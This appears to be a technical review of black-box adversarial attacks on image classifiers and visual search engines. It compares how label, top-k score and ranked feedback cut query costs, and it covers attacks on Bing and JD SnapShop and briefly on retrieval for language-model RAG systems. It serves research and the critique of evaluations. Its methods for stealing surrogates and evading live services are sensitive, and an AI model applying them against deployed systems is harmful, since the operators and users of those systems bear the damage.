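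SignFlip leads because methods that use the score are immature. By 2023, researchers had published dozens of attacks that use only labels and one that uses top-k scores. Seeing the score can't put an attacker at a disadvantage, because the attacker can ignore it and run SignFlip. This experiment can't measure how useful the score would be to a mature attack.

Suya and colleagues followed the 2018 set-up and made only the top score visible. Because k was again 1, their results can't show the value of a longer list either.

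### The same attack with and without scores

A small experiment by Reza and colleagues, in an appendix on the design of their full-score attack GSBA^K, comes closer to measuring how much a score helps. They compared versions of one attack that differed only in how they estimated the gradient at the decision boundary. The attacks were targeted, the classifier was ResNet-50, and for each of 100 photographs, every version started from the same point on the boundary.

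One version weights each random direction by +1 for success or −1 for failure, as HopSkipJumpAttack does. Other versions use the scores to set the weight, and the simplest of these uses the change in the target's score. The following invented example starts from a picture for which "sports car" and "redshank" both score 0.40.

| Change to the picture | "Sports car" | "Redshank" | Weight from a yes or no | Weight from the target's score |
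|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.460 | 0.350 | +1 | +0.060 |
| B | 0.401 | 0.399 | +1 | +0.001 |
| C | 0.420 | 0.430 | −1 | +0.020 |

With yes-or-no answers, the attacker treats A and B as equally good, although A raises the target's score 60 times as much. C raises the score for "sports car", but the attacker counts it as a failure because the score for "redshank" rises more. Reza and colleagues call queries like C anomalous and argue that giving them full weight worsens the gradient estimate.

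When the goal was to put one chosen class first, every version that used scores got closer to the original photograph than the yes-or-no version did with the same number of queries. Weighting by the change in the target's score worked very well whether or not the anomalous queries were included, because their weights are small. Weighting by the gap between the target and its strongest rival worked less well.

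Some of the score-based versions lost this advantage when Reza and colleagues tried the harder goal of filling the top two or more places with chosen classes. The version that adds up the changes in all the target scores did worse than the yes-or-no version. The sum can rise when one target class gains a lot, even if another falls out of the required places. Scores help only when the attack combines them in a way that suits the goal, which supports the view that poor methods held back the adapted Square Attack.

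GSBA^K assumes full scores, but this part of it hardly needs them when the goal is a single class. At the decision boundary, the target and its strongest rival are tied for first. After a small change to the image, the target should normally still rank first or second, so a service that returned the top two scores would usually reveal the target's score. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that top-2 scores work better than yes-or-no answers once an attack has reached the boundary. It gives no evidence that a third, fourth or fifth score would help.

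### Where full scores save the most

The missing scores matter more at the start of a targeted attack. With full scores, GSBA^K starts from the original photograph and raises the target class's score, even if that class begins in 700th place. In a test on 100 photographs, it found its first point on the boundary after a median of about 1,800 queries, at a median ℓ2 distance of 9.82. HopSkipJumpAttack, which must start from a photograph of the target class, needed 20,000 queries to reach a distance of 10.95 on the same type of classifier. An attacker who sees only the top five scores can't follow the target's score from the original photograph, because that score is hidden for most of the search.

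Reza and colleagues ran their main tests on 1,000 pairs of ImageNet photographs. The table gives the success rates of targeted attacks on ResNet-50 with K = 1, and the original Square Attack's rates in brackets. Both attacks had access to the classifier's full scores.

| ℓ2 limit | 5,000 queries | 10,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.4% (3.2%) | 23.4% (8.1%) | 47.5% (16.2%) | 69.9% (29.6%) |
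| 4 | 36.3% (19.3%) | 71.6% (35.5%) | 92.2% (55.5%) | 98.6% (79.6%) |
| 6 | 63.2% (37.4%) | 90.5% (60.1%) | 99.2% (84.5%) | 100% (94.0%) |

A limit of 4 means that a typical colour value changes by about 2.6 on the scale from 0 to 255.

The choice of limit can matter more than the choice of attack. Within 10,000 queries, GSBA^K succeeded on 23.4% of photographs with a limit of 2 and 90.5% with a limit of 6. A comparison between two kinds of feedback is therefore meaningful only if both are tested with the same limit.

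Success also falls as K rises. With a limit of 4 and 20,000 queries, it was 92.2% for K = 1 and 39.2% for K = 4. K here describes the attacker's goal, not the length of the classifier's answer, so these figures show only that a harder goal takes more queries.

The 2025 tests of TEA followed by CGBA-H, which both see only the top label, allow a rough comparison with GSBA^K, a closely related method that borrows its search along the boundary from CGBA. TEA followed by CGBA-H reached a median ℓ2 distance of 4.0 on ResNet-50 after 20,000 queries, so about half its pictures were within a limit of 4. GSBA^K had 36.3% of its pictures within that limit after 5,000 queries and 71.6% after 10,000, so it would have passed half at around 7,000.

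On this evidence, full scores cut the number of queries to about a third. The two studies differed in their photographs and choice of target classes, so the true reduction could easily be twofold or fivefold, but it is far smaller than the 234-fold gap between the first and last rows of the 2018 table.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

The next table shows current results on ImageNet classifiers. For each result, the last column lists the other rows with the same classifier, goal, limit and number of queries.

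| Row | Feedback | Attack | Classifier | Goal | Limit | Query budget | Success rate | Mean or median | Compare with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full scores | GSBA^K, K = 1 | ResNet-50 | targeted | ℓ2, 4 | 20,000 | 92.2% | median distance just over 2 | 2; roughly 3 |
| 2 | Full scores | Square Attack | ResNet-50 | targeted | ℓ2, 4 | 20,000 | 55.5% | median distance between 2 and 4 | 1; roughly 3 |
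| 3 | Top label | TEA, then CGBA-H | ResNet-50 | targeted | ℓ2, 4 | 20,000 | about 50% | median distance 4.0 | roughly 1 and 2 |
| 4 | Full scores | GSBA^K, K = 1 | ResNet-50 | untargeted | ℓ2, 2 | 5,000 | 85.3% | median distance below 1 | none |
| 5 | Top label | DPAttack | ResNet-50 | untargeted | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 1,000 | 97.5% | – | 6 |
| 6 | Top label | ADBA | ResNet-50 | untargeted | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 1,000 | 93.5% | – | 5 |
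| 7 | Top label | ADBA-md | ResNet-50 | untargeted | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 10,000 | at least 99.5% | mean 686 queries | none |
| 8 | Top label | GuidedRay, one example photograph | DenseNet-121 | targeted | ℓ∞, 0.2 | 5,000 | 40.2% | – | none |

Only rows 1 to 3 allow a comparison between kinds of feedback. Square Attack, which uses full scores, did slightly better than an attack that uses only labels. GSBA^K uses the same feedback as Square Attack but beat it by 37 percentage points, much more than Square Attack's lead over the label-only attack. Whether full scores seem almost worthless or very valuable therefore depends on which of the two attacks represents them.

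Row 4 is also relevant to top-k scores. In an untargeted attack with K = 1, GSBA^K uses only the scores of the original class and its strongest rival. These would normally be the top two scores, so a service with k = 2 should allow almost the same attack. In the 2019 tests, HopSkipJumpAttack had a median distance of 2.30 after 5,000 queries on ResNet-50, so fewer than half its pictures would have met the limit of 2. Untargeted attacks may therefore also need far fewer queries when they can see two scores, although the difference would be smaller in a comparison with newer label-only attacks.

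The table has no rows for attacks restricted to top-k scores or ranked labels. Researchers appear to have published no comparable ImageNet results for either in 2025 or 2026. Work on attacks that use labels alone has continued. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, from December 2025, reports that its attacks, ARS-OPT and PARS-OPT, outperformed 13 earlier methods.

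### What makes such tables misleading

Averaging query counts over successful attacks alone can make a weak method look efficient. Suppose one attack succeeds on five easy photographs out of ten, using 200 queries on each. A second attack also succeeds on those five with 200 queries each, and on the other five with 3,000 each. Averaged over successes, the first attack needs 200 queries and the second 1,600, so the better attack appears to need eight times as many. If every failure counts as 10,000 queries, the averages become 5,100 and 1,600. Plotting the success rate against the number of queries avoids the problem, because the curve accounts for failures at every point.

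The query caps also need to match. In the 2018 experiment, attacks with full scores could use up to one million queries. The label-only attack must have had a higher cap, since its median was 2.7 million. With a cap of one million, more than half of its attempts would have failed.

Starting pictures have a large effect on targeted attacks. GuidedRay's success rate nearly doubled when it had 30 photographs of the target class instead of one. Chen and colleagues controlled for this by giving every attack the same starting photograph. That isn't possible when one attack starts from the original picture and another from the target class, as in the 2018 experiment. In that case, a fair test would give both attackers the same photographs and let each decide how to use them.

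Surrogate models can save so many queries that the kind of feedback hardly matters. Suya and colleagues compared three attacks that used full scores.

| Attack | Use of surrogate models | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | none | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | to choose directions | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Hybrid-Square | to make a first attempt | 100% | 117 |

In the original comparison, ODS-RGF, which used four surrogate models, looked better than plain Square Attack. Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack the same four models. Their hybrid first tries adversarial examples made on those models and runs Square Attack only on the pictures for which these fail. This change cut the average number of queries by a factor of 20. A comparison between full scores and labels would not be useful if only one side had surrogates. PARS-OPT, which uses them, therefore needs a separate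 row from ARS-OPT, which doesn't.

The number of queries saved depends on how closely the surrogates resemble the target. *TransferBench*, a benchmark for attacks that combine several surrogates, argues that earlier tests were biased because researchers ran them only in favourable conditions. Those researchers had not examined how the choice of surrogates affects the results, how well the attacks work against more resistant classifiers, or whether the attacks needed to query the target at all. Ilyas and colleagues cite an earlier targeted attack on Clarifai's service that used only surrogates, in which just 18% of the adversarial examples worked.

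Differences between kinds of feedback are hard to see on easy tasks. In an untargeted test on InceptionV3, Square Attack succeeded on about 35% of photographs with its first query, which only adds random noise. The attacker had not yet received any feedback, so the kind of feedback could not have mattered for those photographs. When all attacks succeed on nearly 100% of photographs, the rest of the test may show little difference either. Suya and colleagues recommend testing with targeted attacks, smaller limits and classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples.

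Computing time also matters to an attacker, along with the number of queries. When both attacks received only labels, BayesOpt, which fits a statistical model to past answers before choosing each query, beat RayS at low numbers of queries, but RayS did much better in the same amount of computing time. With full scores, Square Attack beat BayesOpt on both measures. An attacker who pays for each query would reasonably choose a different attack from one who has a copy of the classifier sealed inside a device.

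An attack that succeeds on a laboratory classifier may not succeed on a commercial service. *Do Not Overestimate Black-box Attacks* notes that recent studies report success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, but argues that attacks on cloud services are less effective. It attributes the difference to several common mistakes in how researchers test attacks. Such mistakes could also favour one kind of feedback, for example if a laboratory test supplied exact probabilities and the service returned rounded scores.

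### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment on classifiers appears to vary only k, though such a test would not be hard to set up. The 2018 attack on top-k scores already takes k as a setting, so a researcher could run it with k = 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 on the same pairs of photographs and plot success against queries. The label-only attack could run on ranked lists of the same lengths. The number of noisy copies would also have to vary, because a longer list might give an equally reliable estimate from fewer copies, and using 50 in every run would hide that benefit.

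The step sizes would also need separate tuning for each k. If an attack with k = 10 kept the small steps chosen for k = 1, the target would rarely drop below first place, so the extra nine places would go unused. This may be why the 2017 attack gained so little from the extra places.

The experiment should include a modern label-only attack, such as SignFlip, as a baseline. If the attack with ten ranked labels beat its own one-label version but lost to SignFlip, the extra labels would have helped an outdated method, but a real attacker would still be better off using SignFlip.

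## What do ranked results give an attacker in image search?

Attackers have used ranks more in image search than in classification. A visual search engine given the redshank photograph returns similar pictures, with the most similar first. Small changes to the photograph often change this list, so an attacker can see progress long before the attack succeeds.

### How image search works

An image retrieval system consists of a collection of pictures, called the gallery, and a neural network f that converts any picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Training places the embeddings of similar pictures close together. For a query picture x, the system measures the distance to every gallery picture xᵢ,

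D(x, xᵢ) = ‖f(x) − f(xᵢ)‖²

and returns the n nearest pictures in order of distance.

An image search system never assigns the query to a class, so the attacker has no label to change and no class score to lower. Huang and Shen (2025), in *HUANG*, say this is one reason attacks on retrieval are harder to guide than attacks on classifiers. Even full access to the model doesn't provide class scores, so *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026), a white-box study of place-recognition models, attacks the ranking directly.

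Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) report in *Practical Relative Order Attack in Deep Ranking* that services rarely show the distances they compute. One exception was JD SnapShop, the product search of a large online retailer, which returned a similarity score with each result. Zhou and colleagues ignored these scores because other services may not provide them.

### Counting results or weighting them by rank

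*QAIR* describes an attack that tries to remove all of the original top K results. The attack succeeds when

RList_K(x) ∩ RList_K(x′) = ∅, with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

where RList_K is the set of the first K results. An attacker who learned only whether this condition held would hear "no" until the last original result had gone. The full list allows a graded loss, a number that should fall as the attack progresses.

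QAIR's simpler, count-based loss is proportional to the number of original results still in the list. It ignores their positions, so an attacker could compute it from an unordered set of results.

The relevance-based loss also takes account of where each result ranked before the change and where it ranks now. The result that originally held place i gets the weight

ωᵢ = (2^(K−i) − 1) / Σ (2^(K−m) − 1), summed over m = 1 to K

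and the loss is

L(x′) = Σ ωᵢ × ωⱼ

where j is the place that original result i now holds. Results that have left the list add nothing.

With K = 3, the numerators are 3, 1 and 0, so the weights are 3/4, 1/4 and 0. Suppose a search with the redshank photograph originally returns three redshank pictures, A, B and C, and the attacker wants it to return only unrelated pictures, such as X, Y and Z.

| New list | Has the attack succeeded? | Originals left | Relevance-based loss |
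|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | no | 3 | 9/16 + 1/16 + 0 = 0.625 |
| A, X, B | no | 2 | 9/16 + 0 = 0.5625 |
| X, B, A | no | 2 | 1/16 + 0 = 0.0625 |
| X, Y, A | no | 1 | 0 |
| X, Y, Z | yes | 0 | 0 |

The second and third lists contain the same two originals, so the count-based loss is the same for both. The relevance-based loss is nine times as high for the second list, where A is still first.

The fourth list shows a weakness in the formula. The loss reaches zero while A is still in the list, because the last place has a weight of zero. With K = 16, the value used in most of the experiments, the first place has half the total weight and the first four have 94%. An original result that stays in tenth place adds less than a millionth to the loss. The loss guides the attacker well while original results are leaving the top of the list, but gives little guidance on removing those that remain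 near the bottom. The paper reports that the relevance-based loss reaches zero with a smaller change to the picture than the count-based loss does, though some of that advantage may come from the weights.

### How QAIR uses the loss

QAIR starts from the original photograph and uses a surrogate model to propose directions. Each step takes two queries.

1. On the surrogate, the attacker computes a direction u that moves the query's embedding away from a weighted average of the original results' embeddings.
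2. The attacker queries the current picture and a copy moved by σ along u, then compares the two losses.
3. If the loss falls along u, the attacker moves each colour value by 0.01 in that direction. If it rises, the attacker moves the picture the opposite way. (The published formula has the sign reversed, which would raise the loss.)
4. If the loss hasn't changed after the step, the attacker doubles σ so that the next copy lies further away.

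QAIR tests one direction at a time by comparing two ranked lists. It records only whether the loss rose, fell or stayed the same, and discards the size of the change. Ranks help by making an unchanged loss less common and by showing whether a new list is better when both contain the same number of originals.

The attacker can also use the ranked lists to train the surrogate. The attacker submits an arbitrary picture, receives 1,000 results and picks ten of them, evenly spaced down the list, as the next queries. After three rounds, the attacker has sent 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 queries. Each list of 1,000 results implies 499,500 comparisons, such as "this picture is closer to the query than that one", which the surrogate learns to reproduce. Yes-or-no answers about one attack would not provide comparable training data.

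Before QAIR, *Universal Perturbation Attack Against Image Retrieval* (2018) trained a local model to reproduce a target search engine's ranked lists, first roughly and then in detail near the top. It then used this model to find a single pattern that disrupts the search results for many different pictures. The pattern also altered the rankings on Google Images.

### What the experiments credit to ranks

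The QAIR researchers attacked pictures from three collections: 100 of birds, 250 of eBay products and 250 of clothing. They set K = 16 and a perturbation limit of 0.05. QAIR had a budget of 200 queries per picture, compared with 10,000 for each of three attacks that use only yes-or-no feedback.

The table gives success rates, with the mean number of queries in brackets. The means include failed attacks.

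| Attack | Directions from | Birds | eBay products | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt Attack, yes or no | no surrogate | 4% (9,708) | 28.8% (7,931) | 94.8% (3,017) |
| Sign-OPT, yes or no | no surrogate | 0% (8,833) | 37.2% (6,746) | 49.2% (5,564) |
| HopSkipJumpAttack, yes or no | no surrogate | 0% (10,000) | 42.0% (5,888) | 47.2% (5,379) |
| QAIR, count-based | random noise | 1% (199) | 48.0% (113) | 31.0% (147) |
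| QAIR, count-based | ImageNet model | 32% (152) | 81.2% (60) | 78.4% (65) |
| QAIR, count-based | trained surrogate | 37% (142) | 83.6% (51) | 84.4% (50) |
| QAIR, relevance-based | trained surrogate | 69% (93) | 90.4% (35) | 91.6% (35) |

The last two rows are the best evidence on whether ranks help the attacker. Replacing the count with the rank-weighted loss raised the success rate by about 7 percentage points on products and clothing, and by 32 points on birds. The smaller gains are a little over twice their standard errors, so they are probably real but imprecise. The comparison may not isolate the effect of the feedback, because the surrogate also uses result weights when it proposes a direction. If those weights changed along with the loss, some of the gain came from better proposals.

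The relevance-based loss may help more with birds because the gallery holds about 60 photographs of each species. Sixteen very similar results could change places many times before any leaves the list, and only this loss reflects those changes.

Ranks lower the mean query count mostly by reducing the number of failed attacks. Assuming every failed attack used all 200 queries, successful attacks took about 18 queries with ranks and 22 without on eBay products, and about 46 and 43 on birds. Ranks allowed attacks to succeed on more pictures, probably the harder ones, but didn't make the typical successful attack much faster.

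Surrogates made a larger difference. With the count-based loss, using the trained surrogate's directions instead of random ones added 36 to 53 points. An ordinary ImageNet model provided most of that gain without any stealing queries. Training a surrogate on the target's ranked lists added 2 to 6 points over the ImageNet model and took 1,111 queries per target. Averaged over the test pictures, that is about four extra queries for each product or clothing item and eleven for each bird.

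The surrogate accounts for most of the attack's effect, even without feedback on the attack itself. Before any attack, the first result was a bird of the right species for 61% of the bird photographs. An attack computed entirely on a local model cut this to 20%, and QAIR cut it to 16%. Giving QAIR 1,000 queries instead of 200 raised its success rate only from 69% to 73% on birds and by less than two points on the other collections. The researchers suggest that QAIR stalls because the surrogate does not adapt during the attack.

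The table doesn't isolate the effect of a graded list, because no row tests QAIR with a yes-or-no loss. The closest comparison is between the three yes-or-no attacks and QAIR with random directions, since none of these uses a surrogate. On eBay products, QAIR using its count did better in 200 queries than any yes-or-no attack did in 10,000. On clothing, all three yes-or-no attacks had higher success rates than QAIR but used far more queries.

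The yes-or-no attacks also start from an irrelevant picture, which usually removes the original results at once but leaves too large a perturbation. On eBay products, HopSkipJumpAttack cut the share of searches with a correct first result from 72% to zero, but only 42% of its pictures met the perturbation limit. These attacks also date from 2018 and 2019, and nobody appears to have tried a much faster successor such as DPAttack on image search. The table's gap between 35 queries and several thousand is therefore a poor estimate of how many queries ranked feedback saves.

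### Bing Visual Search

QAIR's best-known result is its attack on Bing Visual Search, which succeeded on 98% of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with an average of 33 queries. The surrogate in this test was a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, so the attacker did not need the 1,111 stealing queries. The surrogate's guesses may have been unusually good because its training data came from the same collection as the test photographs.

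Unlike in the other tests, the researchers required all of the first 100 results to disappear, because Bing's gallery contains thousands of similar pictures for many queries. They also doubled the perturbation limit to 0.1, or about 25/255, which is three times the usual 8/255. Even then, some attacks met the goal without achieving much, because the new results still showed the same kind of object.

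The Bing test did not compare the attack with a yes-or-no attack or with random noise, which would have been a useful check. On JD SnapShop, Zhou and colleagues tried random changes of different strengths and tracked the first five results. With changes of up to 8/255, usually no more than one of the five stayed in the first 50 results. With 16/255, almost all of them disappeared. Bing was less sensitive to very weak noise, so this result may not apply there, but the Bing attack's 98% success within a limit of 25/255 is hard to interpret without knowing what noise alone would do.

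### Rearranging the results

Zhou and colleagues studied a subtler attack, in which the attacker picks k products that already appear near the top of the list and tries to put them in a chosen order while keeping them visible. The motive could be commercial, since shoppers click more often on higher results. A website might display an altered photograph of a popular product so that anyone who searches with that photograph sees a competitor's product first.

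Progress here depends on the order of pairs. The short-range ranking correlation, τ, scores each pair of chosen products as follows:

- +1 if both are visible and in the desired order
- −1 if both are visible and in the wrong order
- −1 if either is missing from the first N results

τ is the average over all k(k − 1)/2 pairs. Suppose the attacker wants the order A, C, B and the service returns A, B, C. Two of the three pairs are right, so τ = (1 + 1 − 1)/3 = 1/3. If B disappears, only the pair A and C still counts in the attacker's favour, and τ falls to −1/3. A perfect order has τ = 1. When every product is visible, τ equals Kendall's rank correlation, a standard measure of agreement between two orderings.

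The attacker then estimates the gradient of τ. The best results generally came from NES, which Ilyas and colleagues used on classifiers, and SPSA, a closely related method. The search starts from the unaltered photograph because a random starting change can push every chosen product off the list. The changed picture and those near it then all score −1, so the attacker can't estimate a gradient from them.

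Unlike the tests on classifiers, these experiments vary the length of the visible list. The table shows the average τ for NES on the eBay collection, with five chosen products and 1,000 queries per picture. The desired order was random, so τ averaged zero before the attack.

| Perturbation limit | Whole ranking visible | First 50 visible | First 5 visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.254 | 0.247 | 0.185 |
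| 4/255 | 0.283 | 0.283 | 0.139 |
| 8/255 | 0.325 | 0.246 | 0.076 |
| 16/255 | 0.368 | 0.152 | 0.030 |

For small changes, the first 50 results were as useful as the whole ranking of about 60,000 pictures. The extra results matter only if the chosen products fall below the top 50. When the whole ranking was visible and changes were limited to 16/255, the products ended up at around place 1,280 on average. A smaller change would therefore suit an attacker who needs the products to stay on the first page.

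However, the length of the list affects the scoring as well as the feedback. A product in 51st place lowers the final τ when N is 50, but not when the whole ranking counts. The numbers in the last column therefore fall both because the attacker sees less and because the task becomes stricter. To separate these effects, an experiment would have to vary the length of the list the attacker sees but score every result on the same length.

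A τ of 0.283 is also a modest success, with 64% of the pairs in the desired order, compared with 50% at the start. A white-box attack on the same model, with the same 4/255 limit but no penalty for products that fall down the ranking, reached 0.932, or 97% of pairs. An attacker can get a useful direction from the ranks, but much less information than from the gradient.

More queries helped, but with diminishing returns. On small clothing pictures, with a perturbation limit of 4/255 and the whole ranking visible, NES reached an average τ of 0.309 with 100 queries, 0.416 with 1,000 and 0.438 with 10,000. Keeping the best of 100 random changes gave 0.233, which shows how readily noise changes the order.

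SPSA rarely put the products in exactly the order the attacker wanted. With five products, the first 50 results visible and pixel changes limited to 4/255, it succeeded in 106 of 1,000 trials on the clothing pictures, after 226 queries on average, and in 66 of 1,000 on eBay products, after 214. Some orders are impossible whatever picture the attacker submits. If the embeddings of three products lie on a straight line in the order A, B, C, no picture can be closest to A, next closest to C and furthest from B.

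On JD SnapShop, which showed 50 results and allowed 500 queries a day, Zhou and colleagues rearranged five products into the order A, E, D, C, B with 200 queries and a change of at most 1/255. On Bing, with a limit of 8/255 and 100 queries, the average τ was 0.452 for five products, 0.152 for ten and 0.001 for 25. Longer orders have many more pairs to satisfy, and 100 queries were too few to make progress with 25 products. Products with tied scores can't be rearranged, and for one photograph of a textbook, the results from 22nd to 50th place had identical similarity scores.

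### Other attacks on retrieval

*DAIR* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021), presented as a decision-based attack, appeared at about the same time as QAIR and also tries to remove all of the top K results. It smooths the measure of success, which otherwise moves in jumps, and uses a surrogate to choose which changes to try. DAIR clearly outperformed earlier decision-based attacks and fooled Bing and the face-search service Face++ with several hundred queries. QAIR averaged only 33 queries on Bing, but the two attacks were not compared in the same test.

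Much of the later work uses ranked results to train a local model, after which the attack needs few queries or none. Huang and Shen, in *Efficient Multi-branch Black-box Semantic-aware Targeted Attack Against Deep Hashing Retrieval*, did this for systems that store each picture as a short binary code. Their targeted attack tries to make the search return pictures of a chosen category. On one system with 32-bit codes and photographs from Flickr, it raised the average precision for the target category from 56% to 77%.

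Researchers have also studied attacks on retrieval for language models that look up documents before they answer. In *The Silent Saboteur* (2025), the attacker sees only the final top k documents and uses them to train a surrogate model. In tests with 50 random queries, the attack succeeded more than 40% of the time on each of two more complex retrieval systems.

*GraphRAG-LTM* (2026) uses the ranks directly. It gives each document from the original results K − r + 1 points, where r is the document's current rank in the top K, and no points if the document has left the list. The attacker replaces words in the query with synonyms and keeps a replacement if the weighted total falls and the meaning stays close enough. Apart from the added 1, this is the score that Ilyas and colleagues gave a target class in 2018. The score drops by one with each rank, whereas QAIR's weights roughly halve.

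Recent image attacks have had other aims. *HV-Attack* (2025) alters a picture so that a system that combines image retrieval with a language model finds the wrong documents and gives worse answers. In its tests, a simpler attack succeeded 75% of the time when the retrieval model was a standard version of CLIP, a widely used model that matches pictures with text, but only 24% when the model had been trained further on the task. No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to repeat QAIR's comparison of count-based and rank-based losses and include stronger yes-or-no attacks.

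### What carries over to classifiers

The losses used in image search are easy to apply to classifiers. An attacker who wants to push all of a classifier's original top five labels out of the list could use QAIR's formula unchanged, with labels in place of pictures. But an untargeted attacker usually needs to displace only the first label, so movement among the other four has no direct value. In image search, every original result that falls or disappears counts towards the attacker's goal.

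Small changes to an image also reorder search results much more readily than a classifier's top labels, because a large gallery often contains pictures that are almost equally close to the query. When Zhou and colleagues searched JD SnapShop with a picture of a vase, the second to fifth results had similarity scores of 0.9370, 0.9360, 0.9350 and 0.9349, so a tiny change could reorder them. Random changes of at most 2/255 usually kept the chosen products in the results but clearly changed their order. As long as a classifier's top labels keep the same order, a rank-based loss is as flat as a yes-or-no answer.

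Targeted attacks face the same obstacle in image search as in classification. The picture an attacker wants to promote has no visible rank until it enters the results, just as "sports car" has no visible rank when a classifier's top-k list contains only shorebirds. QAIR avoids this problem because its goal involves results that are visible from the start, and the relative order attack avoids it by choosing products from the first page.

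Some classifiers work much like search engines. CLIP can classify a picture by comparing its embedding with those of written labels and choosing the nearest, so its ranked labels are retrieval results from a very small gallery. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* attacked CLIP used as a classifier in this way, but let the attacker see only the nearest label. Repeating the experiment with the nearest five labels visible would show whether ranks help when a system retrieves answers like a search engine but has only as many possible answers as a classifier.

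## Does theory say that ranks should beat yes-or-no answers?

In theory, ranks have little advantage over yes-or-no answers at the decision boundary. A yes-or-no answer there is worth almost two-thirds as much as an exact score, and a ranked list of classes usually adds nothing to the yes-or-no answer. Ranks should help more away from the boundary and at points where several classes nearly tie.

The evidence comes from work in optimization theory on how to minimise a function f when each query reveals little about it. The results are easy to misapply to classifiers because "ranking" has a different meaning in that work.

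### Ranking pictures and ranking classes

In optimization theory, an oracle is whatever answers the queries. A comparison oracle takes two inputs and reports which has the smaller value of f. *Zeroth-Order Optimization Meets Human Feedback* (Tang, Rybin and Chang, 2023) defines a ranking oracle as one that takes m inputs and returns the best k in order. In an attack, such an oracle might report that version B of the redshank photograph is closer to "sports car" than version A.

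A classifier's ranked list compares the scores of different classes for a single picture. It may rank "dowitcher" above "oystercatcher" for version A of a picture, but it doesn't show whether either class scores higher for A than for version B. The attacker can compare the target class's place in the two lists, but the place is usually the same in both, and a change can be misleading. For example, if the score for "sports car" falls from 0.10 to 0.09 while the score for "minivan" falls from 0.11 to 0.05, "sports car" moves above "minivan" even though its own score has dropped.

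Yes-or-no answers can provide a better comparison. Cai, McKenzie and colleagues (2022) point out in *A One-bit, Comparison-Based Gradient Estimator* that a label-only attack can be treated as an optimization problem with a comparison oracle. The attack minimises g(d), the distance from the redshank photograph to the boundary in direction d. Each comparison uses the one-query check from Sign-OPT and RayS, which tests a new direction at the current best distance.

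This comparison can give the wrong answer. A new direction might enter the "sports car" region at a distance of 3 and leave it at 4, so the query at 5 fails even though the new direction is better. The comparison is also limited to a new direction and one the attacker has already measured. Ten such queries show which of ten new directions are better than the current one, but not how the ten rank against each other, which a ranking oracle would show.

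### When the answers are noisy

Most of the theorems assume that f is convex, which means roughly that it is shaped like a bowl, with no local minimum higher than the global one. A strongly convex function also curves upwards everywhere at least as much as some fixed parabola. A function is smooth if its gradient changes gradually.

Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012), in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, compared noisy function values with noisy comparisons for functions that are strongly convex and smooth. With n variables, T queries and noise of variance σ², no method that uses noisy values can guarantee an average error below a constant times √(nσ²/T). Their method uses only comparisons and guarantees an error of about √(n³σ²/T), leaving out constants and logarithms. Both bounds halve when the number of queries quadruples, so comparisons match values in how quickly the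 error falls with more queries.

However, the guaranteed error for comparisons is n times the lower limit for values, where n is the number of variables. Closing that gap would take n² times as many queries, or about 23 billion times as many for a picture with 150,528 colour values. The increase actually needed may be far smaller, because this compares one algorithm's guarantee with a limit on all algorithms.

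How much a comparison is worth depends on how its reliability changes near a tie. In the model used by Jamieson and colleagues, an answer is correct with probability at least

1/2 + min{δ₀, μ|f(y) − f(x)|^(κ−1)}

where δ₀ and μ are positive constants. Gaussian noise in the function values gives κ = 2, so comparisons become coin tosses as the two values approach each other. With κ = 1, an answer is equally reliable however close the values are. The error then shrinks exponentially in √(T/n), faster than any method can manage with noisy values. A reliable bit can therefore be worth more than an unreliable number. Most classifiers return the same answer every time they receive the same picture, so noise-free theory fits them better.

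### When the answers are exact

Until recently, methods that used exact comparisons had clearly weaker guarantees than methods that used exact values. The fastest standard methods use the length of the gradient to set their step sizes, but comparisons can reveal only its direction, because doubling f doubles that length and leaves every comparison unchanged.

Richtárik and Mahran (2026), in *Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle*, solved the problem with a method that uses only directions. Each round, it estimates the gradient's direction, searches along that line, and then searches a plane that also takes account of earlier directions. For smooth convex functions of d variables, it needs about d√A comparisons, ignoring logarithms. Here A = LR²/ε measures the required accuracy, where L limits how fast the gradient changes, R is the distance to the solution and ε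 is the permitted error. Exact values also take about d√A queries, and neither kind of answer allows a better rate when A is between 32 and d².

One bit does almost as well as an exact value, even though an exact value can contain unlimited digits. *Near-Optimal Deterministic Exact-Value Complexity for Smooth Convex Optimization* (2026) shows that those digits don't improve a deterministic method's rate at moderate accuracy.

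The logarithms matter for an image the size of a photograph. With d = 150,528 and A = 100, the published formula gives about 4.2 million comparisons for one estimate of the gradient's direction. That is 28 times the 150,529 queries needed with exact values, one for the current picture and one for each colour value. Both figures far exceed the query budgets of recent attacks, which never estimate the whole gradient. The method also has to distinguish values that differ by as little as 5 × 10⁻²³ of LR², and ordinary computer arithmetic may not be precise enough for that.

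Cai and colleagues reduce the dependence on d by assuming that the gradient is concentrated in a few variables. Their method, SCOBO, compares the current point with randomly changed versions of it, then uses one-bit compressed sensing to look for the concentrated gradient that best fits the answers. The number of queries grows in proportion to s, roughly the number of variables that matter, and only logarithmically with d.

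For pictures, the saving depends on whether the gradient is concentrated in a few entries. If its entries follow a bell curve, s is 2d/π, or about 96,000 of the 150,528 colour values, and the method gains little. RayS succeeds by changing large blocks of pixels together, which suggests that useful changes to a photograph have a simple structure, though they are not confined to a few isolated pixels.

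### When the oracle ranks many inputs

Tang and colleagues split a ranking into pairwise comparisons. If an oracle ranks the best three of five inputs, each of the three beats everything below it, which gives 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 comparisons. For each pair, their method, ZO-RankSGD, subtracts the worse input's random direction from the better one's. It then averages these differences to decide where to move.

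The number of comparisons is a poor measure of their value, because many of them share an input. Picking the best of 100 inputs gives 99 comparisons and ranking ten inputs gives only 45, but the full ranking of ten worked better in tests by Tang and colleagues. All 99 comparisons involve the same winning input, so an unlucky direction for that input affects them all.

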